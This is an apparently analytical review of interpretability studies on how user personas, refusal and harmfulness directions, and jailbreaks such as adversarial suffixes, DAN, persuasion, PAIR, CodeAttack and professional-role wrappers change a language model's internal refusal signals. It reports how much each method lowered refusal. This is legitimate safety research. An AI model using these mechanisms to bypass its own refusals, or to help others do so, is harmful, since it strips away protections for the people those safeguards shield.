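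Even the increase in refusal may have little to do with distrust. The published version of *Who's Asking?* also reports how each persona affected inoffensive requests. Llama 2 answered only about 30% of these requests when they followed the unlawful statements, and about 10% when they followed statements identifying the user as a man. There were only about ten of these requests, so the percentages are rough. Being a man doesn't make a harmless request suspicious, so some of the drop probably came from a general tendency not to answer prompts that open with a hundred statements about identity.

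### What steering did

Steering had larger effects than stating a persona, at least in raising the response rate. Steering away from "selfish" raised the rate from 39% to 53%, or 14 percentage points, which the researchers report as a 35% increase relative to the baseline. Steering away from their refusal vector raised it by 3 percentage points, a relative increase of 7.7%.

The result for "selfish" probably overstates the effect somewhat, because it is the highest of the 26 steering results in the table and the team chose the layer that gave the highest response rates across the experiments. But adding the same vector produced the lowest of the 26 results (23%), and chance alone is unlikely to explain both.

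Steering toward a good trait was less effective than steering away from a bad one. Steering with the "altruistic" vector in either direction left the rate at 38%. The two operations mean nearly the same thing, except that the answer describing a better user is "no" for the antisocial vectors and "yes" for the prosocial ones. The team's explanation is that a language model may learn different representations for logically equivalent ideas.

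Ghandeharioun and colleagues also conclude that steering affected harmful requests selectively, because the model kept answering inoffensive ones. But Llama 2 already answered every inoffensive request without steering, so this control couldn't show whether steering away from "selfish" made the model more willing to answer everything. It could only show a decrease, and steering toward "selfish" did reduce the share of inoffensive requests answered to about 70%.

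### The study's refusal vector is not the refusal direction

The main finding, that changing the user persona worked better than changing refusal directly, depends on how the team built its refusal vector. They wrote 100 statements about declining to respond, such as "You do not see it fit to respond", and turned them into yes-or-no questions. They then averaged the differences between the two answers, as they had for the personas.

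The Google vector comes from comparing two answers to the same question, at the answer token, whereas the difference-in-means direction comes from harmful and harmless requests. Neither side of the Google comparison contains a harmful request or a refusal by the model. At best, the vector captures how the model represents agreeing with a description of refusal.

This vector controlled refusal only weakly. Subtracting it raised the response rate to 42%, but adding the vector for preferring coffee raised the rate to 45%. By contrast, Arditi and colleagues almost eliminated refusals in Llama-3 8B by ablating the difference-in-means direction. They used a different model and different requests, and they intervened at every layer, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, the 2024 persona result doesn't show that changing the user persona works better than removing the refusal direction.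 In the abstract of the published version, the claimed advantage is only over "certain more direct attempts" to control refusal.

### Does similarity to the refusal vector predict a persona's effect?

The team computed the cosine similarity between each persona vector and the refusal vector at the layer they used for steering. Across the personas, the mean was 0.59. They single out four antisocial personas with high values:

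| Persona | Cosine similarity with the refusal vector | Response rate after steering away | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.88 | 53% | +14 points |
| Power-seeking | 0.76 | 42% | +3 points |
| Against AI | 0.75 | 40% | +1 point |
| Unlawful | 0.74 | 48% | +9 points |

If a persona vector points the same way as the refusal vector, subtracting it also moves the activation away from refusal. The team therefore argues that geometry alone can predict a persona's effect. "Selfish" fits this well because it has the highest cosine similarity with the refusal vector and the largest effect. The other three personas have almost the same similarity, but their effects range from 1 to 9 points. The claim rests on this general pattern, since the team reports the similarities but not how they correlate with the effects.

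The cosines are also high partly because the team built every vector by subtracting a "no" activation from a "yes" activation, so all of them share whatever the model represents when it affirms something. This is clearest in the refusal and fulfilment vectors, which have opposite meanings. Their cosine similarity never fell much below 0.4 at any layer, and it was close to 0.9 in the early ones. A value of 0.74 is therefore less remarkable than it would be if unrelated vectors scored zero.

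Comparing the persona vectors with each other avoids some of this problem, because they all share the "yes" component. In the middle layers, the vectors began to separate into one group that encourages refusal and another that discourages it, and the separation grew in later layers. This is better evidence that the user's perceived character and refusal are related inside the model.

The "selfish" vector has a cosine of 0.88 with the refusal vector, so its component perpendicular to the refusal vector is $\sqrt{1 - 0.88^2} \approx 0.47$ of its length. Subtracting the "selfish" vector raised the response rate by 14 points, while subtracting the refusal vector raised it by 3. If the two vectors were equally long, subtracting "selfish" would move an activation only 88% as far along the refusal vector. Either the "selfish" vector was much longer, or most of its effect came from the perpendicular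 component. In the second case, movement along this refusal vector would not be the main reason the model answered.

Alignment looks much weaker in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, which compares the difference-in-means direction with a vector for a compliant assistant persona, extracted from contrasting system instructions rather than yes-or-no answers. The cosine similarity was −0.18 in Llama-3.1-8B and −0.28 in Qwen2.5-7B, both 2024 models. The negative sign is expected, since compliance opposes refusal, and both values are well outside the ±0.045 range that random directions produced. Because this vector describes the assistant and not the user, the result doesn't contradict the 2024 cosines. It does suggest that the values for user personas might be much lower if measured against the usual refusal direction.

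### Charitable readings of a request

To find out why a persona changes refusal, Ghandeharioun and colleagues used Patchscopes, a method that copies an activation from one prompt into another and has the model describe what the activation represents. They steered the model toward or away from "selfish" as it processed a harmful request, copied the request's final activation into a second prompt, and asked the model for the motivation behind the request.

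When steered away from "selfish", the model gave charitable descriptions. For example, it described a request for misinformation about a current event as an interest in a fictional study that would make readers think critically, and it attributed a request to make a loud noise with household items to a wish for a relaxing project. Steering toward "selfish" made the model more likely to attribute bad motives to the user.

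The team then turned this into a measurement. They had the model complete a sentence about the user's motives and compared the probabilities of "good" and "bad":

$$m = \frac{p_{\text{good}} - p_{\text{bad}}}{p_{\text{good}} + p_{\text{bad}}}.$$

If "good" has a probability of 0.03 and "bad" has 0.01, $m$ is 0.5, and swapping the two probabilities makes it −0.5. After subtracting the value for the unsteered request, they found that steering away from "selfish" gave higher scores than steering toward it.

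If this is how personas work, the model refuses less because it interprets the request as less harmful. But the copied activation already contains the vector the researchers added. A vector meaning "this user is not selfish" could make the description more favorable even if the model never uses it to interpret the request.

Some samples also leave it unclear whose character the vector changed. After steering away from "selfish", the team asked the model what an unspecified "they" were likely to do. One continuation listed asking for permission to access files, explaining their own capabilities and learning the user's preferences. These sound like the actions of a software assistant rather than a user, so the vector may have changed the assistant persona as well. In another sample, after steering toward "selfish", the model was supposed to describe a question about trademarks but instead declined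 to advise on unethical activities, which looks more like refusal than a more negative view of the user.

The team's second argument that personas do more than disable a safeguard compares steering with early decoding, which generates the first token of the reply from an intermediate layer and skips the later layers. With early decoding, the best single layer gave a response rate of 40%, but about 55% of the requests succeeded at one layer or another, so different layers seem to block different requests. With persona steering, counting successes at any layer added only 4% on average to the result from the best layer. Steering at the best layer therefore worked on much the same requests as steering at other layers, which fits a change in how the model represents the user better than the removal of a particular check.

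### How far the 2024 result carries over

The team also tested a second model, Gemma 7B (2024), and found mixed support for the idea that a good impression of the user reduces refusal. They steered at many layers in turn and counted a request as answered if steering at any of them produced an answer. The model answered 82% of requests when steered toward "curious" and 58% when steered away, as the idea predicts. But "selfish", which had the largest effect in Llama 2, made almost no difference (59% toward, 61% away). "Power-seeking" had the opposite effect to the one expected (79% toward, 58% away). A preference for coffee, which should be irrelevant, had a similar effect (78% toward, 58% away).

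Llama 2 also refused unusually often. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on harmless classification tasks with gender, racial, religious or disability personas. Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the requests to rate how offensive a text was, compared with 6% for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.1% for Llama 3.2 3B. The Qwen models followed the same trend. Gemma's rate rose instead, from 0.2% in the first 7B model to 13% in Gemma 2 9B. All of these models date from before 2025.

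Llama 2 13B refused about 75% of the time on that task even without a persona, and personas added only 12 points. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues mainly studied personas as roles for the model to adopt, and their tasks were harmless, so their results don't show whether a newer model would give a dangerous answer to a trusted user. Based on their results, though, a newer Llama would probably react less strongly to a hundred statements about identity than Llama 2 did.

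### What a newer model infers about the user

A more recent experiment tests what a model infers about its user from the conversation. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, worked with Llama-3.1-8B (2024), Qwen3-8B (2025) and OLMo-3-7B. They use two copies of the same model. The first copy reads a conversation, and a learned map $A$ compresses its activation $h$ at the last token into 128 numbers. A second map $B$ adds those numbers to the activation of the other copy:

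$$v_{\text{user}} = A\,h, \qquad \tilde{h}' = h' + B\,v_{\text{user}}.$$

The second copy answers multiple-choice questions about the user, such as their likely education or intent, without the conversation in its input. Training adjusts $A$ and $B$ until these answers match those the model gives when the conversation is included. The 128 numbers must therefore encode what the model has inferred about the user.

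Four of the study's 13 traits lie along nearly the same line, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91. The line runs from users who are benign, friendly, trusting of AI and tolerant of its errors to users who are adversarial, hostile, skeptical and intolerant. This may be partly because the training data combined about 27,000 ordinary conversations with 31,000 adversarial prompts. Training on that mixture could naturally produce a single line from ordinary users to people attempting jailbreaks.

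In Llama-3.1-8B, the projection onto this user-intent direction separated refused from answered prompts with an AUC of 0.94 across 390 prompts (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). This alone is weak evidence that refusal depends on the user, because the model can infer bad intent from a harmful request. The steering result is stronger evidence, because refusal of a fixed set of harmful requests fell from 98% to 62% when the team shifted the inferred intent from adversarial toward benign. Random vectors of the same size and a vector for the user's gender had much weaker effects.

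These controls make it unlikely that steering simply disrupted the model, but the user-intent direction may overlap with the refusal direction or the harmfulness direction. If the steering vector had a component pointing away from refusal, adding the vector would reduce refusal even if the model's representation of the user's intent played no part. Removing that component and checking whether refusal still falls could separate the two explanations.

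Holmov and colleagues also found that a model may represent a trait the user states differently from one the model infers. They put explicit statements about the user before ordinary tasks and trained probes (simple classifiers that read activations) to recover the stated trait. In Llama, these probes scored 0.99 out of 1 on similar statements but only 0.43 on the model's inferences from natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 on both.

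The first set of probes may have learned only to detect the wording of the statements. Even so, the gap is a reason for caution in research on credentials, because a model can represent that the user has claimed to be a nurse without representing the user as a nurse. A probe trained on such claims would then score well even though the user persona had hardly changed.

A single direction also may not be enough to describe the user. *User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models*, which ICML 2026 lists with only an abstract, divides the user persona into knowledge, intent, emotion and belief, each with subcategories. According to the abstract, a model represents user personas in coherent subspaces of a few dimensions each, not along one generic user direction. Projections onto directions within these subspaces predict whether the model will refuse an individual prompt.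 Intervening along these directions changes the user profile that the model infers, but the abstract doesn't claim that it also changes refusal. The abstract gives no effect sizes or model names.

This is compatible with the single line that Holmov and colleagues found, since their four traits all concern how friendly or hostile the user seems. But a user who gives a credential, such as "I am a nurse", says something directly about their knowledge and only indirectly about their intent. If a model represents knowledge and intent in different subspaces, it could come to represent the user as an expert without becoming less likely to refuse.

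### The missing experiment on credentials

None of these studies measures how a bare credential, such as "I am a nurse", changes a request's projection onto the refusal direction. A search of arXiv found no such measurement either, though one may exist.

The closest measurements involve other kinds of user context. *Risk and Refusal* projects disclosures of suicidal thoughts onto a refusal direction, and *EmoRSS* (2026) uses paired versions of requests to examine whether emotional wording changes refusal-related representations. Other experiments add a professional role to a request, but they also add a scenario. A model's trust in the user may also affect refusal through a different mechanism.

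The 2024 persona results are a poor substitute because they are old and because being law-abiding is equally relevant to every request. Being a nurse, by contrast, is a reason to ask about a maximum dose but not about a bank's login page. If a credential works by supplying a reason, averaging its effect over 100 unrelated requests could hide it almost entirely. A better test would put the same sentence before requests it explains and requests it doesn't, with a benign match for each. If the projection fell for both the dose and the login page requests, that would suggest general reassurance or just the effect of extra text. If it fell only for the dose request, with no change in its benign match, that would be the first good evidence that the credential itself had moved the request along the refusal direction.

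## Do jailbreaks that add context lower the refusal signal or the harm signal?

Researchers have measured jailbreak prompts far more often than credentials, and some of those prompts add a role or a justification to the harmful request. The usual explanation for why jailbreaks work is that the prompt lowers the refusal signal, so the model answers a request it would otherwise refuse (the suppression hypothesis).

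The first evidence came from a jailbreak that contains no context. Arditi and colleagues found one adversarial suffix that worked across many requests to Qwen 1.8B Chat, a small model from 2023. They took 128 harmful instructions that the model refused and ran each one alone, with the suffix, and with a random string of the same length. At the last token of the prompt, the cosine similarity with the refusal direction was high for the plain instructions and stayed high with the random strings, so extra text alone didn't lower it. With the suffix, it fell to about the level of 128 harmless instructions.

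The team also traced where the fall came from. Because the residual stream is a running sum, the projection at the last token splits into separate contributions:

$$\hat{r} \cdot x = \hat{r} \cdot x_0 + \sum_c \hat{r} \cdot o_c,$$

where $x_0$ is the token's embedding and $o_c$ is the output of component $c$, an attention head or an MLP. The eight attention heads that contributed most on harmful instructions contributed much less when the suffix was present. Normally these heads attend to the tokens of the instruction. With the suffix in place, their attention shifted to the suffix. A long backstory might divert attention in the same way, but this experiment covers only one optimized string in one small model.

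Other papers extended the claim to more kinds of jailbreak. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, cite several, including *Understanding Jailbreak Success* by Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), that found jailbreak prompts close to harmless requests at the last token, or low in similarity with the refusal direction. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, likewise report a marked decline in cosine similarity for jailbreak prompts, and they built a training method on that observation. Their account of the measurement doesn't identify the model or the jailbreaks, so it's unclear whether any of the prompts contained stated user context.

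These findings don't show whether the model stopped registering the request as harmful. At the last token, prompts that the model is about to answer tend to resemble each other, so a low refusal signal there may show little more than that the jailbreak worked. A credential might make a question about a drug look legitimate, or it might only make the model less likely to refuse a request that it still registers as harmful.

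### Reading harm and refusal at different tokens

Zhao and colleagues tried to separate the refusal signal from the harm signal by reading activations at the last token of the user's message and at the last token of the marker that starts the assistant's turn. Neither position comes before the end of the request, so activations at both can carry information about all of it. They used Llama 2 7B (2023), Llama 3 8B (2024) and Qwen2 7B (2024).

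They compared these positions because deleting the template tokens after the user's message changed the models' behaviour. The table gives the share of harmful AdvBench requests that each model refused.

| Model | With the template tokens | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2 7B | 98.0% | 81.3% |

They take this as a sign that the refusal signal may not form until the model has processed those tokens. That's plausible, but a prompt without its usual ending is also unlike anything in the model's chat training, and the study counted refusals by looking for stock phrases. In one example, Llama 2 was asked for a tutorial on manipulating people and began an article about magic tricks, which is neither a refusal nor obviously harmful. Most requests were still refused, so the template tokens can't be the only source of refusal.

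The clustering test gives better evidence. The researchers averaged the activations of harmful requests that the model refused, giving a centre $\mu_H$, and of harmless requests that it answered, giving a centre $\mu_B$. They then compared any other activation $h$ with both centres:

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_H) - \cos(h, \mu_B).$$

If the two cosines are 0.7 and 0.5, then $s$ is 0.2 and the request belongs with the refused harmful ones. This score is closely related to the measurements described earlier. If the two centres have the same length $c$, then

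$$s(h) = \frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert} \cdot \frac{\mu_H - \mu_B}{c} = \frac{\lVert \mu_H - \mu_B \rVert}{c}\,\cos(h, \mu_H - \mu_B),$$

which is the cosine similarity with the difference in means, multiplied by a constant.

Harm and refusal go together in both centres, so the model's mistakes are the informative cases. Llama 3, for instance, refused a question about an options-trading strategy because the strategy's name includes the word "strangle". That question should fall near the answered harmless requests if activations cluster by harm, and near the refused harmful ones if they cluster by refusal. Harmful requests that the model answers should show the opposite pattern.

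At the end of the request, the mistakes mostly fell on the side that matched their harmfulness, in all three models and across layers. At the end of the tokens that start the assistant's turn, they fell on the side that matched the model's behaviour. This pattern appeared in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers in Llama 2. In tests that included neighbouring tokens, only the last token of the request sorted both kinds of mistake by harm in every model.

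The two positions seem to have been compared using different sets of answered harmful requests, which may account for some of the contrast between them. The models refused nearly all AdvBench requests under the normal template, so to find answered harmful requests for the assistant start, the researchers had to add Sorry-Bench, a benchmark that includes categories models often fail to refuse. For the other position, they could use requests that the model answered once the template tokens were removed.

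A further analysis of Llama 2 avoids this problem by scoring the same requests at both positions. It averages $s$ over all layers at the end of each request to get a harm signal, and at the end of the assistant start to get a refusal signal. The harm signal was clearly negative for harmless requests that the model refused, and still positive for many harmful requests that it answered. After fine-tuning on up to 400 examples of harmful compliance, a model also answered new harmful requests, though its harm signal for them hardly changed.

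### A test that sets the two directions against each other

These correlations don't show that the model uses a separate harm signal. To test causation, Zhao and colleagues took a difference in means at each position, which gave a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the assistant start. In Llama 2, these directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1. For comparison, held-out requests that the model refused averaged 0.57 with the refusal direction, and those it answered averaged −0.14.

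Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to the models' activations on harmless requests could make them refuse. In Llama 3, at the most effective layer for each direction, the harmfulness direction caused refusal of 94% of these requests and the refusal direction 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in Llama 2 and Qwen2, so a model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it.

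Since both directions can cause refusal, the researchers needed a task in which harm and refusal call for different words. They placed a question after each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A harmless request now calls for the word that sounds like a refusal. If a direction represents harm, adding it should change "No" to "Certainly". If it represents refusal, the answer should remain "No". In Qwen2, the models' answers tended to change as follows:

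| Request | Steering | Usual answer | Answer after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Toward harmfulness | No | Certainly |
| Harmless | Toward refusal | No | No |
| Harmless | Away from refusal | No | Certainly |
| Harmful | Away from harmfulness | Certainly | No |
| Harmful | Away from refusal | Certainly | Certainly |

In the third row, steering away from the refusal direction switched the model's answer from "No" to the agreeable word. If the direction represented harm, steering away from it would have made a harmless request seem even safer, and the answer would have stayed "No". The results were similar for the other models and for other wordings of the question.

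However, the test didn't treat the two directions in quite the same way. The team steered along the harmfulness direction only at the tokens before the question. Steering along the refusal direction at those tokens had almost no effect, so the team steered along it at every token, including the assistant start. Smaller models sometimes ignored the question and responded to the original request, so the team had to find a suitable wording for each model. Also, if the refusal direction slightly raised perceived harm while strongly favouring the word "No", only the second effect would be visible. The result is strong evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgment of harm in a way that the refusal direction doesn't, but it doesn't prove that the refusal direction contains no information about harm.

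*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) partly reproduced the separation between the harm and refusal directions. In Llama-3.1-8B (2024), the two directions were most similar around layer 12 of 32 and diverged in later layers. Across five model families, the separation within the prompt was clearest in Llama and Gemma and weaker in Mistral and Qwen. So a drop along one direction can include a drop along the other, depending on the model and layer.

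### Suffixes, templates and persuasion

Because harm and refusal have separate signals, we can measure how a jailbreak changes each one. Zhao and colleagues compared three types of jailbreak: adversarial suffixes, templates and persuasion. Templates place the request inside a fixed text, which gives the assistant a persona in the paper's example. Persuasion rewrites the request using techniques people use on each other, and the paper's example claims an educational purpose.

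Suffixes and templates generally gave a negative refusal signal, but in some cases the harm signal remained high. Persuasive prompts sometimes had a negative harm signal, meaning that they registered as harmless. The paper concludes only that not every jailbreak reverses the model's judgment of harm.

Some figures come from a detector that the team built from the harm signal. It flags a request whenever the signal is positive, so its accuracy on successful jailbreaks equals the share of them that still registered as harmful. The last column covers harmful requests that the model answered without any jailbreak.

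| Model | Suffix | Template | Persuasion | No jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 41.6% | 93.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.0% | 100.0% | 65.0% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100.0% | 53.5% | 75.0% | 54.6% |

The suffix results are consistent and may resolve a disagreement. Arditi and colleagues noted that Zou and colleagues (2023) had found a representation of harmfulness that adversarial suffixes barely altered, which seemed to conflict with their own result. Both results could be right if a suffix lowers the refusal signal but not the harm signal.

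Templates fit the same pattern in the two Llama models but not in Qwen2, where almost half of the successful template prompts registered as harmless. Persuasion lowered the harm signal most clearly in Llama 2, where only 41.6% of successful persuasion prompts still registered as harmful. In the two newer models, that share was higher than for requests without a jailbreak. Those requests came from Sorry-Bench and may be less blatantly harmful, so they are a poor baseline. It would be better to compare the harm signal of the same request before and after persuasion is added.

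Part of the variation may come from the harmfulness direction itself. In Qwen2, the direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the directions for other kinds of harm, whereas the corresponding refusal directions averaged 0.89. Steering requests in that category away from harm with the category's own direction changed the answer to "No" every time. The direction for political campaigning did so for 32% of them, and an average over all categories did so for 52%. So a harm signal computed from one mixture of topics could be low because the request concerns a different kind of harm. These differences between categories were larger in Qwen2 and Llama 3 than in Llama 2.

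Persuasion is the closest of the three types to a backstory, but still a weak guide to what a backstory does. The persuasive example states a purpose but says nothing about who the user is. It also turns a demand for an attack plan into a hypothetical exercise about defence, so a fall in the harm signal could come from the stated purpose or from the milder wording. The prompt's ending could matter too, because the harm signal is measured at the final token of the user's message. The persuasive example ends with a reassurance, while the template example ends with the plain harmful request. This could add to the difference between persuasion and templates, but the ending can't explain everything, since prompts ending in a nonsense suffix still registered as harmful.

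### Three attacks with three different signatures

Chua and colleagues applied the same two directions to a different set of attacks, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Although their paper appeared in July 2026, both of these models are from 2024. They extracted each direction from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, and they measured successful attacks of three types:

- DAN, a family of prompts that give the assistant an unrestricted persona.
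- PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request until the target answers.
- CodeAttack, which disguises the request as a programming task.

In Llama, at layer 27, ordinary harmful prompts had high projections on both the harm and refusal directions, and benign prompts had low projections on both. DAN prompts kept the harm signal but lost the refusal signal, as most templates did in the earlier study. CodeAttack lowered both signals, so its prompts looked much like benign ones. PAIR prompts activated the refusal direction but had a negative harm projection, and the model still gave a harmful answer.

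PAIR's harm projection was negative at nearly every layer. The researchers suggest that the rewritten requests resemble educational or safety-minded text, which the model represents as less harmful than benign prompts. But some of the strongest effects were in layers 0 to 4, where activations still largely reflect individual words. At least some of the effect may therefore come from the requests' vocabulary, not from the model representing the whole request as harmless.

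Qwen doesn't show the same three signatures. Only CodeAttack behaved as it did in Llama. DAN and PAIR both had moderate to high projections on both directions, with DAN closer to ordinary harmful prompts. The PAIR result is hard to reconcile with the paper's comparison across layers, which reports a negative harm signal for PAIR in Qwen too. This may be partly because the first result uses projections and the second uses cosine similarities. The researchers say the signatures replicate, but on these results it's safer to treat the full pattern as a finding about one Llama model.

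The harm signal could also return during the reply. To test this, the team extracted new directions from the first 32 tokens of harmful, benign and refused replies. In both models, replies to DAN and PAIR registered as strongly harmful, and replies to CodeAttack as moderately harmful. A model can thus produce text that it represents as harmful even when the prompt did not register as harmful.

These replies also scored high on the refusal direction for reply tokens, which is puzzling because the researchers built that direction by subtracting harmful replies from refusals, so a compliant harmful reply should score low. They measured each attack at the token where its signal peaked, which probably makes the signals look stronger than they are over most of the reply.

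### What remains of the suppression hypothesis

PAIR is a counterexample to the simple hypothesis that every successful jailbreak lowers the refusal signal in the prompt. *HARC* claims in its list of contributions that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction, but claims in its abstract that they suppress either refusal or harmfulness. Only the claim in the abstract fits the PAIR result.

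The simple version could still be right. PAIR's refusal signal was high compared with benign prompts, but it may have been lower than for the same request asked directly, and too low to trigger a refusal. The signal could also reflect cautionary language in the rewritten request. And layer 27 of 32 is late enough that the direction may mostly reflect the opening words of a reply. Deciding between these explanations would require comparing each rewritten prompt with its original and testing whether adding more of the refusal direction restores the refusal.

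It's also possible that refusal normally needs both signals, and that PAIR succeeds because the harm signal is missing. The steering results count somewhat against this, because adding the refusal direction alone made Llama 3 refuse every harmless request. But that intervention was strong, and a moderate refusal signal may not be enough by itself.

Broadening the hypothesis to "either signal or both" makes it fit the Llama results, but also makes it much harder to refute. Only a successful attack that leaves both signals high would contradict it, and DAN comes close to doing that in Qwen.

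Assigning a persona to the assistant often lowers the refusal signal and leaves the harm signal in place. This is the best-supported result for context-based jailbreaks, but it concerns the assistant's persona rather than the user's. There is less evidence on justifications. Chua and colleagues tested persuasion as an attack, and in Llama it was the most successful of the four they scored, but they didn't measure its projections. None of the experiments isolates a claim about who the user is, and persuasion and PAIR also rewrite the request. Separating the effect of context from the effect of new wording requires leaving the request unchanged, as Chowdhury and colleagues do in their roleplay experiments.

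The table covers only successful attacks, on models from 2023 and 2024 that answer without reasoning first.

| Attack type | Refusal signal in the prompt | Harm signal in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffix | Low | Usually remains high |
| Template, including DAN | Usually low; moderate to high for DAN in Qwen-2.5 | Usually remains high; mixed in Qwen2 |
| Persuasion | No clear separate result | Sometimes low, most often in Llama 2 |
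| Automated rewriting (PAIR) | Active | Negative in Llama-3.1; unclear in Qwen-2.5 |
| Request disguised as code (CodeAttack) | Low | Low |

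## What happens inside a model when a professional role surrounds an unchanged request?

Chowdhury and colleagues wrote four wrappers that place an unchanged harmful request inside a piece of professional work: an academic threat analysis, a military intelligence briefing, a red-team exercise (an authorised simulation of an attack) and a historical case study. They put 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench into each wrapper, and did the same with matched benign requests. The four main models were Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, all from 2024, and Qwen3-14B, from 2025.

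### The role belongs to the assistant

Each of the four wrappers assigns the model a professional role (analyst, officer, tester or historian) and asks it to write the document that such a person would write. None of them identifies the user.

The study manipulates the assistant persona, whereas a sentence such as "I am a threat analyst" would act on the user persona. A model might infer something about a user who assigns it a professional role, perhaps that they work for the same organisation, but the team didn't measure this. The results show how professional framing affects the model's internal signals, but not how much a user's credential lowers refusal. They are still a reasonable guide to what to look for when someone runs the experiment on credentials.

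The wrappers also contain much more than a job title. They follow the request with a list of what the document must cover and rules that require technical vocabulary and tell the model to set ordinary ethical limits aside. Users who mention their profession don't add any of this, so the team's tests of the separate parts are a better guide to the effect of a role than its tests of the complete wrapper.

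### How far refusal fell

The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model refused, with the wrapped figures averaged over the four wrappers.

| Model | AdvBench, plain | AdvBench, wrapped | HarmBench, plain | HarmBench, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.9 | 5.9 | 54.2 | 10.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7 | 4.2 | 41.0 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.5 | 5.7 | 49.5 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99.4 | 0.0 | 69.8 | 0.0 |

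Wrapping the requests lowered refusal rates from 41.0–99.4% to 0–10.4%. The newest model refused almost every plain AdvBench request and none of the wrapped ones. The three older models refused 13 to 21% of requests wrapped as a historical case study, the highest rate for any wrapper, and no more than 2% of those in the academic and military wrappers.

Most of the models received a default system message with the plain request but not with the wrapped one, so the wrapper wasn't the only thing that changed. The missing system message can't be the main reason that the models stopped refusing, though, because the complete wrapper still cut average refusal in the three 2024 models from 78.0% to 4.4% in later runs that treated the system message consistently. Those runs used different labels and about half the requests. Gemma's low starting rates in the original comparison also look like an underestimate,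 since in the later runs it refused 98.8% of plain AdvBench requests and 67.4% of plain HarmBench requests.

### Retention at the request and transfer to the reply

For the internal measurement, the team used the score described earlier, $\rho = (\boldsymbol{\delta} \cdot \mathbf{r})/\lVert \mathbf{r} \rVert^2$, which gives the fraction of the plain harmful–benign difference $\mathbf{r}$ that remains in the wrapped difference $\boldsymbol{\delta}$. They call it harmfulness retention (HR) when measured at the request tokens and refusal transfer (RT) when measured at the assistant start.

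Suppose, with invented numbers, that the difference at the request is $(4, 3)$ without the wrapper and $(5, 0)$ with it. Then HR is $(5 \times 4 + 0 \times 3)/25 = 0.8$. Suppose also that the wrapper changes the difference at the assistant start from $(6, 8)$ to $(2, 0)$. Then RT is $(2 \times 6 + 0 \times 8)/100 = 0.12$. In this example, the model still separates the harmful request from the benign one while it reads them, but little of that separation remains where the reply begins.

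The real scores look much like this. The next table shows AdvBench scores averaged over the last quarter of the layers. "Reversed" requests are those the model refused when plain but not in the wrapper, and "kept" requests are those it refused both times.

| Model | HR, reversed | HR, kept | RT, reversed | RT, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.803 | 0.834 | 0.141 | 0.297 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.802 | 0.739 | 0.114 | 0.263 |
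| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.746 | 0.735 | 0.094 | 0.303 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.756 | none kept | 0.067 | none kept |

Retention at the request was about 0.75 to 0.80 when refusal reversed, and nearly the same when the model kept refusing. In the three older models, transfer was lower when refusal reversed (0.09 to 0.14) than when it held (0.26 to 0.30). Transfer scores were higher on HarmBench but followed the same order (0.17 to 0.25 when refusal reversed, 0.35 to 0.40 when it held). Chowdhury and colleagues call this pattern safety-relay attenuation: the model still represents the harm but passes less of it on to the point where the answer starts. This fits the separation of harmfulness from refusal that other researchers found using different directions and jailbreaks.

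Transfer was low even when the model still refused. In refused requests with a score of 0.3, the wrapper had removed about 70% of the original difference at the assistant start. No single threshold separates refusal from compliance in every wrapper. In Llama, requests that the model complied with in the historical wrapper had an average transfer of 0.26, while those it refused in the military wrapper averaged 0.15. The score separates refusal from compliance much better within one wrapper than across wrappers.

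Some of the kept groups are also tiny. With the academic wrapper, Llama still refused only four AdvBench requests, compared with 453 reversed ones, and Gemma still refused none. The team therefore repeated the comparison using only wrappers with at least 5, 10 or 20 kept refusals. They also measured both groups against one common $\mathbf{r}$, taken from separate requests, because each group originally had its own. The gap in transfer remained in every version. With the common reference, it was 0.22 to 0.45, and all the confidence intervals excluded zero. The difference between reversed and kept requests is therefore probably real, at least for the historical and red-team wrappers, which supply most of the kept refusals.

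### Did the difference shrink or turn?

A low transfer score can come from a shorter difference vector or from one that points elsewhere. The score is, to a very close approximation, the product of a length ratio and a cosine:

$$\mathrm{RT} \approx \frac{\lVert \boldsymbol{\delta} \rVert}{\lVert \mathbf{r} \rVert} \times \cos(\boldsymbol{\delta}, \mathbf{r}).$$

In the invented example, the length falls from 10 to 2, a ratio of 0.2, and the cosine is 0.6. Multiplying the ratio by the cosine again gives 0.12. In the three 2024 models on AdvBench, the difference at the assistant start kept 17 to 29% of its length, and its cosine with the original was 0.35 to 0.53. At the request, it kept 88 to 99% of its length, and the cosine was about 0.8.

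The wrapper both shortened the difference vector and changed its direction, but the shortening distinguished the outcomes more reliably. In all 20 combinations of model, benchmark and wrapper that contained both reversed and unreversed requests, the length ratio was lower for the reversed requests. The cosine was lower for them in 13 of the 20.

### Why the scores don't settle the mechanism

Only the role and the scenario could have lowered retention at the request, because the task and rules come after it and can't change its activations. A wrapper made up only of instructions placed after the request would have a retention of exactly 1 in any of these models. High retention is therefore less surprising than it sounds. The team acknowledges this and doesn't treat the difference between the two scores as proof that information was lost between the two places.

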